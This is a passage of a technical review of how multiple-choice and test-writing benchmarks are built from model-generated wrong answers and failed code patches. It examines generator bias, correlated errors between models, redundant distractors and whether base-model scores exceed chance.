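Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built *SWAG*, a set of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. Each question describes a scene, such as a woman sitting down at a piano, and offers four endings. The correct ending usually comes from the video's next caption, and a small language model wrote the wrong ones.

They made the wrong endings tempting with a procedure called adversarial filtering:

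1. The language model writes 1,023 endings for each scene.
2. Simple classifiers train on 80% of the questions to tell real endings from machine-written ones. They use clues of style, such as length and word choice.
3. On the other 20%, the program replaces wrong endings that the classifiers spot easily with ones that fool them.
4. The program splits the questions again at random and repeats the process until the classifiers do little better than guessing.

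Crowd workers then checked the remaining endings. The best model of the time got 59.2% of the questions right, compared with 88% for people.

BERT, a language model that Google released later that year, soon scored over 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues investigated why in *HellaSwag* (2019). When they hid the scene and trained BERT on the endings alone, it still scored 74.8%, and it scored 60.4% when they also shuffled the words in each ending. BERT had mostly learned to recognize machine-written text, using clues that the simpler classifiers had missed.

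They then repeated the filtering with BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the classifier. With endings from SWAG's original language model, filtering never pushed BERT's accuracy below about 75%. With endings from GPT, an early OpenAI model, it fell below 30%. Even with a strong classifier, the filtering therefore needed a good generator.

The finished HellaSwag has 70,000 questions, with wrong endings that GPT wrote and BERT-Large filtered. Both models also took the test:

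| Test-taker | Part in making the questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Filtered the wrong endings | 47.3% |
| GPT | Wrote the wrong endings | 41.7% |
| BERT-Base | None | 40.5% |
| ESIM+ELMo, the best model on SWAG at its release | None | 33.3% |
| People | Checked the endings | 95.6% |

The two models that helped make the questions scored higher than the other models, which is evidence that helping did not severely handicap them. But HellaSwag has no unfiltered version for comparison, so BERT-Large might have led by more without the filter. The models had also trained on thousands of HellaSwag questions, which gave GPT practice in rejecting its own endings. The base models tested on Patch MCQ get no such practice.

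The filter also selected some endings that were not really wrong. On the questions from video captions, people initially scored only 60%. Zellers and colleagues raised the human score to 94% by having crowd workers rate the endings and replacing the machine-written ones that seemed realistic. Correct patches among the distractors cause the same problem, but they are much harder to find than realistic endings.

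### A test with 18 filters

HellaSwag used a single filter for its final questions, so its results can't show whether another filter would have changed the ranking. Phang, Chen and colleagues tried 18 filters in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*.

They started with four existing question sets. Two of them, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

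Each of 18 language models was used in turn as the adversary, the model that the questions were meant to be hard for. In each round of filtering, 64 simple classifiers tried to answer the questions using the adversary's internal representation of the text. The program removed every question that at least three-quarters of the classifiers answered correctly. Phang and colleagues then tested fully trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

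The filtering made the questions harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Guessing would score about 33%.

The ranking of the models also depended on the adversary. Filtering with strong adversaries narrowed the MNLI and SNLI scores to a range of about ten points, so a few questions could move a model several places, and some of the change in ranking was probably noise.

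Almost every model fell in the ranking, typically by several places, when it faced questions filtered with its own pretrained version. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. No model rose, and noise doesn't explain the drops.

People also disagreed more about the questions left by stronger adversaries. Five people had labeled each MNLI question, and their average agreement was 88.5% on the full set, 87.2% on the questions left by the weakest adversary, and 73.2% on those left by the strongest. This resembles the problem with better patch generators, whose supposed failures include more correct patches.

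Phang and colleagues found similar signs in ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool a particular model. In the last two rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored near chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance, so it must have favored the wrong answers. The researchers recommend testing a wide range of models on such questions and not using the target model's score to measure difficulty.

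These results make the handicap in patch exams plausible, but the procedures differ. Phang and colleagues' filter selected whole questions that were hard for the adversary, whereas someone building a patch exam selects wrong options because they fail tests, whether or not they mislead any model. The models that fell in the ranking also shared a pretrained model with the adversary, and two products from the same company are usually less closely related than that.

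### How often models make the same mistake

If related models share more mistakes than unrelated ones, a generator's patches are more likely to mislead its relatives. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards of general-knowledge questions:

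| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The chance figure is lower for HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options, compared with four on Helm.

These baselines assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. If one of three wrong options is so implausible that no model picks it, two unrelated models will agree half the time when both are wrong. Errors in the answer key also inflate the measured agreement, because two models that both choose the correct option count as making the same mistake. The gap between 60% and 33% therefore overstates how much the models' own flaws overlap.

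Kim and colleagues estimate that on HuggingFace, sharing a company adds 6.6 percentage points to the rate at which two models agree, and sharing a base architecture adds another 7.6. On Helm, sharing a company adds only 2.2 points.

Their estimates also imply that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 5 points more often on HuggingFace and 13.5 points more often on Helm. On Helm, high accuracy had a much larger effect than a shared developer.

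Models from different companies can also make very similar errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy would produce by itself:

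κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models. For questions with k options,

c_exp = a₁ · a₂ + (1 − a₁) · (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. Suppose each model gets 70% of a set of four-option questions right and always answers with certainty. Independent models would agree on 0.49 + 0.03 = 52% of the questions. If these two agree on 76%, κ is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5. A value of 0 would mean that they agree no more than independent models.

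Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, so base models may share fewer mistakes with post-trained generators than those generators share with each other.

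Goel and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to choosing among patches. Nine models judged written answers by other models without seeing the correct answer. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers as correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% for the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B.

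This is the best evidence here that a generator's mistakes could mislead related models. It suggests that GLM-5.2's wrong patches would mislead GLM-4.5-Air more than they would mislead an unrelated model of similar ability. But the judges saw one answer at a time, and the questions were not about code.

### Shared mistakes in code

Studies of code have counted models' errors, but they haven't tested whether one model will choose another's faulty patch.

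*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) looks for common causes behind wrong programs. One task depended on how values were arranged on a grid, but several programs used only overall quantities such as the grid's size. Many of the programs had the same fault, even though they failed different tests. Of 34 solutions, 11 came from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and six from DeepSeek-Coder-v2, which suggests that some models repeat particular mistakes.

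Removing duplicate patches by comparing their test results can miss some duplicates, because two patches can fail different tests due to the same misunderstanding. A question that appears to offer three different mistakes may therefore offer only one.

By contrast, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) found in *Unreliable in Practice?* that the types of error varied strongly between models and programming languages. They examined 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed, written by seven models. These results may not apply to patches that run normally but contain faulty logic.

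Models also tend to fail on the same problems. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) analyzes 114 programming tasks that models consistently failed and finds four patterns: misunderstanding which problem to solve, using a flawed or incomplete algorithm, mishandling unusual inputs, and getting the output format wrong. Two models can both mishandle unusual inputs and still write very different code, so a shared category of error is much weaker evidence than a shared wrong answer.

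### Using one model's errors to help another

In *The Value of Being Wrong*, Zhao and Yu (2026) used models that answer questions about images to test whether a collection of one model's errors is useful to other models. Yu is also the first author of the Patch MCQ paper.

Zhao and Yu run a model on labeled images and save the ones it gets wrong. When the model later makes a first guess about a new image, the system finds saved images that prompted similar wrong guesses and shows them to the model with their correct answers. A model that tends to mistake song sparrows for fox sparrows might therefore see a correctly labeled song sparrow before it gives its final answer.

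This works partly because the errors recur. In a bird identification test, 94.2% of one model's mistakes on new images repeated a confusion between two species that it had made before. On open-ended questions about images, only 3.0% of its mistakes exactly repeated an earlier pair of correct and wrong answers, although the wrong answers were usually related in meaning to the right ones. Writing a patch is more like the open-ended task, since there is no fixed list of possible mistakes.

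Zhao and Yu then swapped the collections among five models, three from the Qwen family and two from Google's Gemma family. Using another model's collection instead of its own changed a model's score by between −1.98 and +1.69 points. Swapping raised the score in 12 of 20 cases on the bird test but lowered it in 16 of 20 on the open-ended questions, where the average change across all 20 was −0.66 points.

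Adding Qwen2.5-VL-7B's own past errors raised its open-ended score by 4.6 points. Replacing them with another model's errors changed the score by less than 0.4 points, so nearly all the benefit remained. The bird test is less informative because adding errors helped only slightly there.

Swapping collections between models showed no consistent advantage for collections from the same model family. On the open-ended questions, Gemma-3-4B lost 1.55 points with the collection from Gemma-3-12B and 0.50 with the one from Qwen3-VL-8B.

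These results suggest that different models have trouble with many of the same images. They don't show that one model's wrong answers would mislead another, because the system uses those answers only to find relevant images and then shows the correct labels. A distractor presents the wrong answer itself as a possible choice.

### Model families in Patch MCQ

Three of the ten base models that Yu and colleagues test on Patch MCQ have relatives among the models that wrote the options:

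| Evaluated model | Relative | What the relative wrote | Likely direction of any bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | GLM-5.2 | Wrong actions | Lower score |
| Gemma-4-26B | Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash | Wrong actions | Lower score |
| Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 | Some of the correct actions | Higher score |

Yu and colleagues report no test for family effects, but one of their results is suggestive. On the SWE-bench Verified questions, Kimi K2 ranked first when the models answered without reasoning, scoring 59.7% compared with 55.2% for the next model. When the models reasoned first, it scored 52.3% and came sixth. In the related experiment where models had to continue the agent's run themselves, Kimi K2 came fifth on SWE-bench Verified tasks.

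When Yu and colleagues scored each option alone, DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked out the correct actions slightly more often than Kimi K2 did. If the pattern above arose because Kimi K2 easily recognized code from its relative, Kimi K3, we might expect Kimi K2 to lead on this measure too.

Yu and colleagues could split Kimi K2's score by the author of the correct action. If its lead came mostly from questions where Kimi K3 wrote the correct action, and other models showed no similar pattern, the similarity between the two Kimi models would be a likely explanation. This check would need no new questions or test runs.

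### Leaving out one family

A more general test would rebuild the exam without one family of generators. To test the GLM family, Yu and colleagues could:

1. Record which model wrote each wrong action.
2. Replace every GLM-5.2 action with another company's failed action from the same point in the same run, and drop questions that have no replacement.
3. Give the original and rebuilt versions of the remaining questions to all ten base models.
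4. Compare the change in GLM-4.5-Air's score with the average change for unrelated models.

The last comparison is necessary because GLM-5.2's mistakes may be unusually likely to mislead any model. If removing them raises GLM-4.5-Air's score by 6 points and the unrelated models' scores by 2, the family effect is about 4 points. If every score rises by 6, the replacements are easier for all the models and there is no sign of a family effect.

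The builders could also run the check by replacing a similar number of Claude actions instead. If the exam is robust, neither change should affect the ranking much. For Kimi K2, they would remove the questions whose correct action came from Kimi K3, because the bias would come from the correct actions.

Small effects would be hard to detect. If the replacements changed whether a model was right on a fifth of the 756 DeepSWE questions, the margin of error for its change in score would be about 3 points. GLM-4.5-Air and Gemma-4-26B are less than 1 point apart on that set when they reason first, so an effect too small to detect could reverse their order.

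The builders could also use the answers they already have to test whether GLM models share mistakes. Among questions with exactly one wrong action by GLM-5.2, they could count how often GLM-4.5-Air chooses that action when it answers wrongly. If it does so 45% of the time and unrelated models of similar ability do so 35% of the time, the GLM models probably share mistakes.

Outsiders can't run these tests on APTBench, because Qin and colleagues don't name the models that wrote its patches.

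### Does a diverse pool solve the problem?

Family effects might hardly matter if the distractors come from many different models. If each distractor comes from one of seven generators chosen at random, about 37% of three-distractor questions contain a patch by any given generator. With 20 generators, about 14% do. If a patch by a related model lowered a model's score by 10 points on the questions where it appeared, the overall loss would be 3.7 points with seven generators and 1.4 points with 20.

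Phang and colleagues similarly suggest that using a diverse set of adversaries in adversarial filtering might reduce the harm to any one model, although it would take more resources and would not solve the problem of disputed questions.

The reply is sound when the generators make different mistakes, but it fails when they share mistakes that only some of the evaluated models are prone to. In that case, replacing a GLM patch with a Claude patch would change the author but keep the mistake that misleads those models.

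A simple model shows the limit. Suppose that each generator's patches, used alone, would move an evaluated model's score up or down relative to the other models by a typical amount s. If n generators contribute equally and their effects have correlation ρ, the typical shift for the combined pool is roughly

s · √((1 + (n − 1) · ρ) / n)

With s set at 6 points, the results are:

| Generators | Unrelated effects (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
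|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

When the effects are uncorrelated, adding generators almost removes the bias. At a correlation of 0.5, more than two-thirds of the bias remains even with 100 generators. Nobody has measured this correlation for patches, but there is reason to doubt that it is zero. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that capable models make similar mistakes even when different companies developed them, and a builder would choose capable models to write subtle distractors.

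Shared mistakes would also weaken the leave-one-family-out test. If Claude and GPT models make the same errors as GLM-5.2, removing GLM's patches will barely change the scores, and the exam will look fairer than it is. A builder could guard against this by making a second version of the exam with wrong patches from a very different source, such as failed attempts by human programmers. If the ranking changed substantially, the original ranking would depend partly on mistakes the generators share.

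## Experiments that run tests against failed patches

Some benchmarks ask a model to write tests for an issue, rather than judge patches by reading them as it would in a multiple-choice exam. Researchers then check whether those tests reject failed patches.

In this format, the model never sees the patches, so it can't pick out the right one by its length or style, and it has no answer letters to guess among. However, the model has to explore a repository and write code that runs, which makes the format a poor fit for base models. The official tests still decide which patches count as correct, so the answer key can contain the same errors as before.

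### How OmniCode uses failed patches

Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026) built *OmniCode* from 494 issues in 28 Python, Java and C++ projects. Writing tests is one of its four task types.

The failed patches came from four fairly weak models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B and GPT-4.1-nano. The models worked inside Agentless, a program that leads a model through fixed steps such as finding the faulty code and editing it. The goal was three failed patches per issue, but some issues have fewer because the output was unusable or repeated attempts didn't produce a wrong fix. The test-writing task leaves out issues with no failed patches.

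For the Python issues, Sonwane and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash correct files and told it to introduce one or two subtle bugs in each, changing as few lines as possible. They kept only the versions that turned out to be wrong.

OmniCode counts a model's tests as successful if they pass on the gold patch and fail on every failed patch. The invented Astropy patch, which fills the table with 0s instead of copying the right values, removes the false dependencies that the user reported but also removes true ones. A test that checks only for false dependencies would fail on the old code and pass on the gold patch, so it would satisfy the usual matching rule. But the test would also pass on the patch with the 0s, so OmniCode would count it as a failure.

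The extra condition lowers scores considerably:

| Model | Language | Gold patch only | Gold patch and failed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | C++ | 22.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Java | 7.8% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | C++ | 43.8% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Java | 28.4% | 20.9% |

Sonwane and colleagues conclude that many of the tests capture only superficial behavior. They don't report checking whether the failed patches were wrong, and a test would also lose credit for accepting a correct patch that was mislabeled as wrong. But weak generators write few correct patches, so mislabeling probably explains little of the drop. The C++ figures are imprecise because the scores are consistent with a total of only 44 tasks, which would make Qwen's 4.5% two tasks.

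DeepSeek's 25.0% is the best test-writing score in any of the three languages, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek writes the best tests. Each model had a budget of $2 per task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often spent it all before submitting anything. It submitted tests for only 27.3% of the C++ tasks and 20.3% of the Java tasks. On the tasks where it submitted, its success rates were 49.8% and 43.8%, compared with 33.3% and 24.0% for DeepSeek. The tasks that Claude finished may have been easier, but its low overall score is partly due to its price.

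### What kinds of mistakes the patches contain

Sonwane and colleagues also had a language model sort 100 of the failed Python patches into six categories. The model saw the issue, the failed patch and the gold patch. The categories were:

- Wrong layer: the patch changes the wrong component, or treats a symptom.
- Partial fix: the patch repairs some of the affected code and misses the rest.
- Undisciplined: the patch includes unrelated edits, duplicated code or typing errors.
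- Contract violation: the patch breaks a rule that other code relies on.
- Removed safeguard: the patch deletes or reverses a check.
- Edge cases: the patch fails on unusual values.

The "undisciplined" category was the largest, and many patches also fell under "wrong layer" or "contract violation". One might expect this from small models that don't understand the repository well. Stronger models would probably produce more partial fixes and missed edge cases, which are harder to detect.

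The sorting is weak evidence, though, because Sonwane and colleagues report no human check of it and the result depends on the categories offered. When the choices were "partial", "unnecessary" (the patch made needless changes) and "incorrect" (the whole approach was wrong), most patches were labelled incorrect rather than unnecessary.

The sorting model may also have called an edit unnecessary simply because the gold patch didn't include it. The failed Python patches add 3.9 lines on average, while the developers' add 16.9. These averages cover somewhat different sets of issues, but patches this short can't contain many unrelated edits.

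### Why a benchmark also needs correct patches

OmniCode's rule would probably give full credit to some tests that reject correct patches. Suppose a model had seen the developers' fix for the Pylint issue and wrote a test that only checks whether the function `get_annotation` exists. The test would pass on the gold patch and fail on any failed patch that lacks the function, but it would also reject every correct patch that gives the function another name.

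A benchmark can detect this problem only if it includes several correct patches. *SWEPatchTest* has 27,749 correct patches alongside its failed ones, and the correct patches can look very different from one another. In one issue involving the Redis database, scripts could write a large number in scientific notation, which a Redis command then could not read. One correct patch changes how the script formats the number, and another changes a conversion rule in a separate library. Both would pass a test that runs a script and checks the stored number, but only one might pass a test that checks for a call to a particular function.

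Hua Lu and colleagues, who built the benchmark, measure three things about the tests that a model writes for a task:

- g is 1 if the tests fail on the old code and pass on the gold patch, and 0 otherwise.
- w is the share of the task's failed patches that the tests reject.
- c is the share of its correct patches that the tests accept.

Averaging each of these over all 619 tasks gives the gold recognition rate, the wrong-patch detection rate and the correct-patch acceptance rate. The joint rate is the share of tasks on which all three equal 1:

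joint rate = (number of tasks with g = w = c = 1) / 619

If a run crashes or times out for reasons unrelated to the patch, the tests get no credit for accepting or rejecting it. The patch still counts toward the total, so a model can't improve its score by writing tests that don't run.

| Model | Recognizes the gold patch | Rejects failed patches | Accepts correct patches | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
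| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest joint rate (95% interval: 6.95% to 11.47%), but its lead over the two Claude models could be due to chance.

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests reject about 90% of the failed patches but accept only half of the correct ones, so many of their rejections are mistakes. Suppose someone used them to check 100 patches by a strong model, of which 80 are correct. At these rates, the tests would reject about 18 of the 20 wrong patches and up to 40 of the correct ones. If the rejected patches were then used as wrong answers in an exam, more than two-thirds of those answers could be correct patches.

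Kimi K3's results show even more clearly why rejection alone doesn't measure correctness. Its tests rejected every failed patch on 49.43% of the tasks but recognized the gold patch on only 33.12%, so on at least 16% of the tasks they rejected every failed patch without recognizing the gold patch. Most of these tests probably fail on nearly any code.

*SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from planted errors, shows a similar gap. Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 63.70% of the planted errors, but they both failed on the old code and passed on the gold patch for only 29.80% of the issues.

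Flawed tests can still be useful in large numbers. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 40 patches and 40 tests for each issue in SWE-bench Verified. They discarded the tests that didn't fail on the old code, ran the rest on every patch and submitted the patch with the best results. This resolved 60.4% of the issues, up from 48.0% with one patch and one test. Choosing patches with the official tests resolved even more, so choosing with the model's own tests sometimes meant submitting a wrong patch when a correct one was available.

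### A disagreement over Caddy

One task in *SWEPatchTest* shows how hard it can be to decide which test is right. Caddy is a web server whose `default_bind` setting lists the network addresses it should use. A user reported that Caddy wouldn't start if the list had more than one address. The fix had to allow several addresses and let individual sites override the setting.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that fails on the old code and passes on the gold patch. It still disagrees with the official tests about two of the other patches:

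- It accepts patch 65, which the official tests reject. The official tests check the order of the addresses, while the model's test ignores it.
- It rejects patch 13, which the official tests accept. The model's test expects an error when the list is empty, and the official tests don't.

The issue doesn't specify either behavior. SWEPatchTest counts both disagreements against the model, but they aren't equally serious. Expecting an error for an empty list is a requirement the model made up. Ignoring the order is a reasonable reading of the issue, unless the order affects how Caddy works.

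In a multiple-choice exam, patch 65 could become a distractor, even though it may do everything the user asked for.

Over the whole task, GPT-5.6 Sol's test rejected 66.2% of the failed patches and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones. Someone would have to compare each disagreement with the issue to find out how many are the model's errors.

### How to read a joint rate of 9%

The joint rate is very strict, because a single wrong verdict on any patch fails the whole task. The average task has about 89 failed patches and 45 correct ones. If a model's tests had a 99% chance of rejecting each failed patch, independently of the others, they would reject all 89 only 41% of the time. The same tests would have a higher joint rate on a smaller set of patches.

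Errors in the answer key have a similar effect. If 1% of the labels were wrong and the errors were scattered at random, a perfect set of tests would agree with every label on only 26% of the tasks. Real errors probably cluster in tasks with poor official tests, which would leave more tasks free of them. Even so, the highest achievable joint rate is unknown and may be well below 100%.

Lu and colleagues tried to keep such errors out. They started with 1,144 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE. A language model scored the official tests for strictness and weakness, people reviewed the results, and 849 tasks remained. This step removed 37% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, while OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

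They then had a panel of models write tests and dropped 230 tasks on which the panel consistently reproduced the issue, so the final scores measure performance on hard tasks rather than typical ones. If GPT-5.6 Sol had met all three conditions on all 230 dropped tasks, its joint rate on the full 849 would have been 34%. The true figure must be lower, since reproducing the issue is only one of those conditions.

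There is some evidence that the three rates measure a useful skill. Lu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples of test writing, chosen either by gold recognition alone or by the verdicts on correct and failed patches. The second set raised the model's joint rate from 2.26% to 3.23%. The model also fixed more bugs, resolving 70.24% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified instead of 69.47%. Both differences are small, and Lu and colleagues didn't test whether they could be due to chance.

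### Where the patches come from

*SWEPatchTest* takes its failed patches from much stronger models than OmniCode does. Its inventory lists 23 models from seven families, ranging from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. These models make subtler mistakes, which should make the benchmark harder but also lead to more correct patches being mislabeled as failed.

The inventory doesn't give the number of patches per model, so readers can't tell whether a few models wrote most of the failures. All four models in the table above are on the list. A model that misunderstands an issue may write a wrong patch and then, from the same misunderstanding, a test that accepts it. Lu and colleagues could check for this by comparing how often each model's tests accept its own failed patches and those of other models.

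To remove near-duplicates, they reduced each patch to the lines it adds and deletes. They compared the patches by their short sequences of characters, giving less weight to sequences that many patches share. They kept only one of any two patches with a similarity of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. When more than 128 correct or failed patches remained for a task, they chose 128 that differed as much as possible from one another.

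This method removes patches with nearly the same text, but it misses patches that make the same mistake in different code.

### Planting errors on purpose

A builder who doesn't want to depend on whatever mistakes models happen to make can create them deliberately. Sun and colleagues start from the developers' fix and break it. Software engineers call a deliberately broken version of a program a mutant. *SWE-Mutation* has 2,636 mutants for 800 issues, which an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 made in four steps:

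1. Find the code to change. The agent may edit only the files that the gold patch changed, and it sees which parts of them run during the fail-to-pass tests.
2. Plant an error from a list of strategies. For example, a program that should send messages once it has collected 50 might wait for the 51st, because the agent replaced "at least 50" with "more than 50".
3. Check the mutant. The code must compile, and at least one fail-to-pass test must fail.
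4. Keep the hard ones. A model writes ten sets of tests for the issue, and the mutants that get past the most sets stay in the benchmark.

Planting errors gives the builder more control than collecting failures does. The builder knows the location and type of each error, and can plant errors in patches for easy issues that every generator would solve. But mutants are less realistic, because they keep the developers' overall design. An agent that misunderstands an issue may edit the wrong file, which the first step rules out for mutants.

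Sun and colleagues measured realism on 100 mutants from 25 issues. For every issue, at least one mutant failed a test that had also exposed the original bug. Simple automatic edits, such as swapping one operator for another, produced such a mutant for only 38% of the issues. But the third step already requires a mutant to fail such a test, so the result is weak evidence about whether real programmers or models make these mistakes. A better check would compare the mutants with failed patches from agents working on the same issues.

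The mutants are harder to detect. On average, tests written by seven models caught 39.81% of them, compared with 71.04% of the automatic edits. Some of this difference arose because Sun and colleagues had already removed the mutants that model-written tests caught most easily, but hadn't filtered the automatic edits in this way.

Planted errors aren't always wrong, either. One of the strategies changes an error message from "Resource not found" to "The requested item does not exist". The program still works, but an official test that checks the exact wording fails. A model's test could reasonably ignore the wording, and SWE-Mutation would count that as a missed error.

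An example from Babel, a program that translates new JavaScript into older versions, also raises questions about the third step. Babel rejected some valid code that followed a function with a certain kind of default value. The mutant handles that case but fails when the code follows a simpler function. Qwen3-Coder's test repeated the case from the bug report and missed the error, while a Claude model's test used a simpler function and caught it. But the developers' new test, as Sun and colleagues print it, is identical to Qwen3-Coder's, so it should have missed the error too. The mutant should then have been thrown out unless another fail-to-pass test caught it.

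### Swapping the model that plants the errors

Sun and colleagues also tested for generator bias. A Claude model had made the mutants, so they checked whether Claude models had an advantage. They had DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Coder make new mutants for all 500 Python issues, then retested seven models on a related task, repairing incomplete tests. Nobody appears to have run this kind of experiment on multiple-choice patch questions.

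Every score fell by 0.56 to 1.44 percentage points, and the seven models stayed in the same order. With DeepSeek's mutants, the two Claude models lost 0.99 points on average and the other five lost 0.69. With Qwen's mutants, the averages were 1.41 and 1.15. Any advantage the Claude models had was about 0.3 points, far too small to distinguish from chance.

This result is reassuring for SWE-Mutation but less so for exams built from failed patches. All three generators started from the same fixes and followed the same list of strategies, which probably made their errors more alike than the mistakes generators make on their own in failed patches. A model that writes tests also never has to choose between a correct patch and an attractive wrong one, so the experiment couldn't detect a handicap in making that choice.

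### How many different failures are enough?

A thousand failed patches may contain only a handful of different mistakes. This inflates scores if the common mistakes are easy to catch, because a model gets credit for catching the same mistakes repeatedly.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, propose a way to measure this redundancy. They work with programming contests, where people submit many wrong programs for the same problem. They record the result of every official test on every wrong program, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass:

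| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Programs B and C fail the same tests, so the benchmark needs only one of them. More generally, a row is redundant if it can be formed by adding or subtracting multiples of other rows. The rank of the table is the largest number of rows with no such redundancy, which is 3 here. Programs A, B and D are enough to represent all four.

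The same number limits how many tests are needed. Test 3 fails exactly when test 1 or test 2 fails, so it doesn't help tell these programs apart, and tests 1, 2 and 4 are enough.

Several sets of programs would usually work, so Luo and colleagues search for one whose members share as few failed tests as possible. Initial filtering left 33,846 wrong programs for 1,133 problems, and this selection reduced the number of programs to 13,400. The finished benchmark, *TC-Bench*, has 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, or about 11 per problem.

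Redundant wrong programs greatly inflated scores. On 100 of the problems, one method of writing tests caught nearly 100% of all the wrong programs but only a little over 50% of the selected ones. Picking 20 wrong programs at random didn't help, because a random sample contains the same common mistakes. Luo and colleagues also argue against using five wrong programs for every problem, since many problems have more than five independent patterns of failure and a few have nearly 30.

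The method doesn't transfer easily to patches, because SWE-bench issues have too few informative tests. The typical issue has a single fail-to-pass test, and about half of Claude 2's failed patches had no effect the tests could detect. Such patches for the same issue have identical rows, even if their mistakes are very different. Luo and colleagues also exclude any problem where every wrong program fails the same test, and this rule would eliminate much of SWE-bench.

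Someone building a multiple-choice benchmark could run tests written by many different models on the failed patches for an issue. Two patches that get the same result on every test probably share a mistake, so a question needs only one of them. Some tests could be wrong about what the issue requires, because the builder would use them only to tell the patches apart.

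## What benchmark scores show about difficulty and prediction

Base models score low on many patch questions. They may be unable to tell correct code from incorrect code, but low scores can have other causes. The more practical question for companies that use these exams is whether the scores predict how well a model will fix bugs after post-training.

### APTBench scores and the guessing range

Qin and colleagues gave both kinds of patch question to 14 base models in 2025:

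| Base model | Fix Patch | Test Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 66.0% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.0% | 24.9% |
| GLM-4.5 | 37.1% | 29.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.3% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32.3% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.3% | 24.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 29.3% | 21.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.7% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.9% | 25.0% |
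| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 24.1% | 25.4% |
| Mean | 34.5% | 26.0% |

The score expected from guessing depends on the number of options, which is probably four. With three options, guessing would score 33%, and every model's Test Patch score would be below chance. With five, guessing would score 20%, and models of very different sizes would all be slightly above chance.

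With four options and n unrelated questions, about 95% of pure guessers score within

25% ± 1.96 · √(0.25 · 0.75 / n)

This gives 22.4% to 27.6% for the 1,060 Test Patch questions and 19.4% to 30.6% for the 232 Fix Patch questions. Nine of the 14 Test Patch scores and seven of the 14 Fix Patch scores are in these ranges.

The Test Patch range should be wider because many of its questions share an issue, and a model's guesses on those questions may tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, the 1,060 questions about 300 issues count as only 300 independent guesses, and the range becomes 20.1% to 29.9%. All 14 Test Patch scores fall within this wider range.

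The Test Patch results could therefore have come from models with no skill at the task. At least one model did show skill on Fix Patch, where Kimi K2 got 153 of 232 questions right and guessing would get about 58.

### How much invalid questions can explain

The NVIDIA audit classified 42.5% of the Test Patch questions as invalid. A model that answered every valid question correctly and every invalid one incorrectly would score 57.5%. If it guessed on the invalid ones, it would score about 68%. The best of the 14 models scored 29.2%, so invalid questions can't be the only cause of the low scores.

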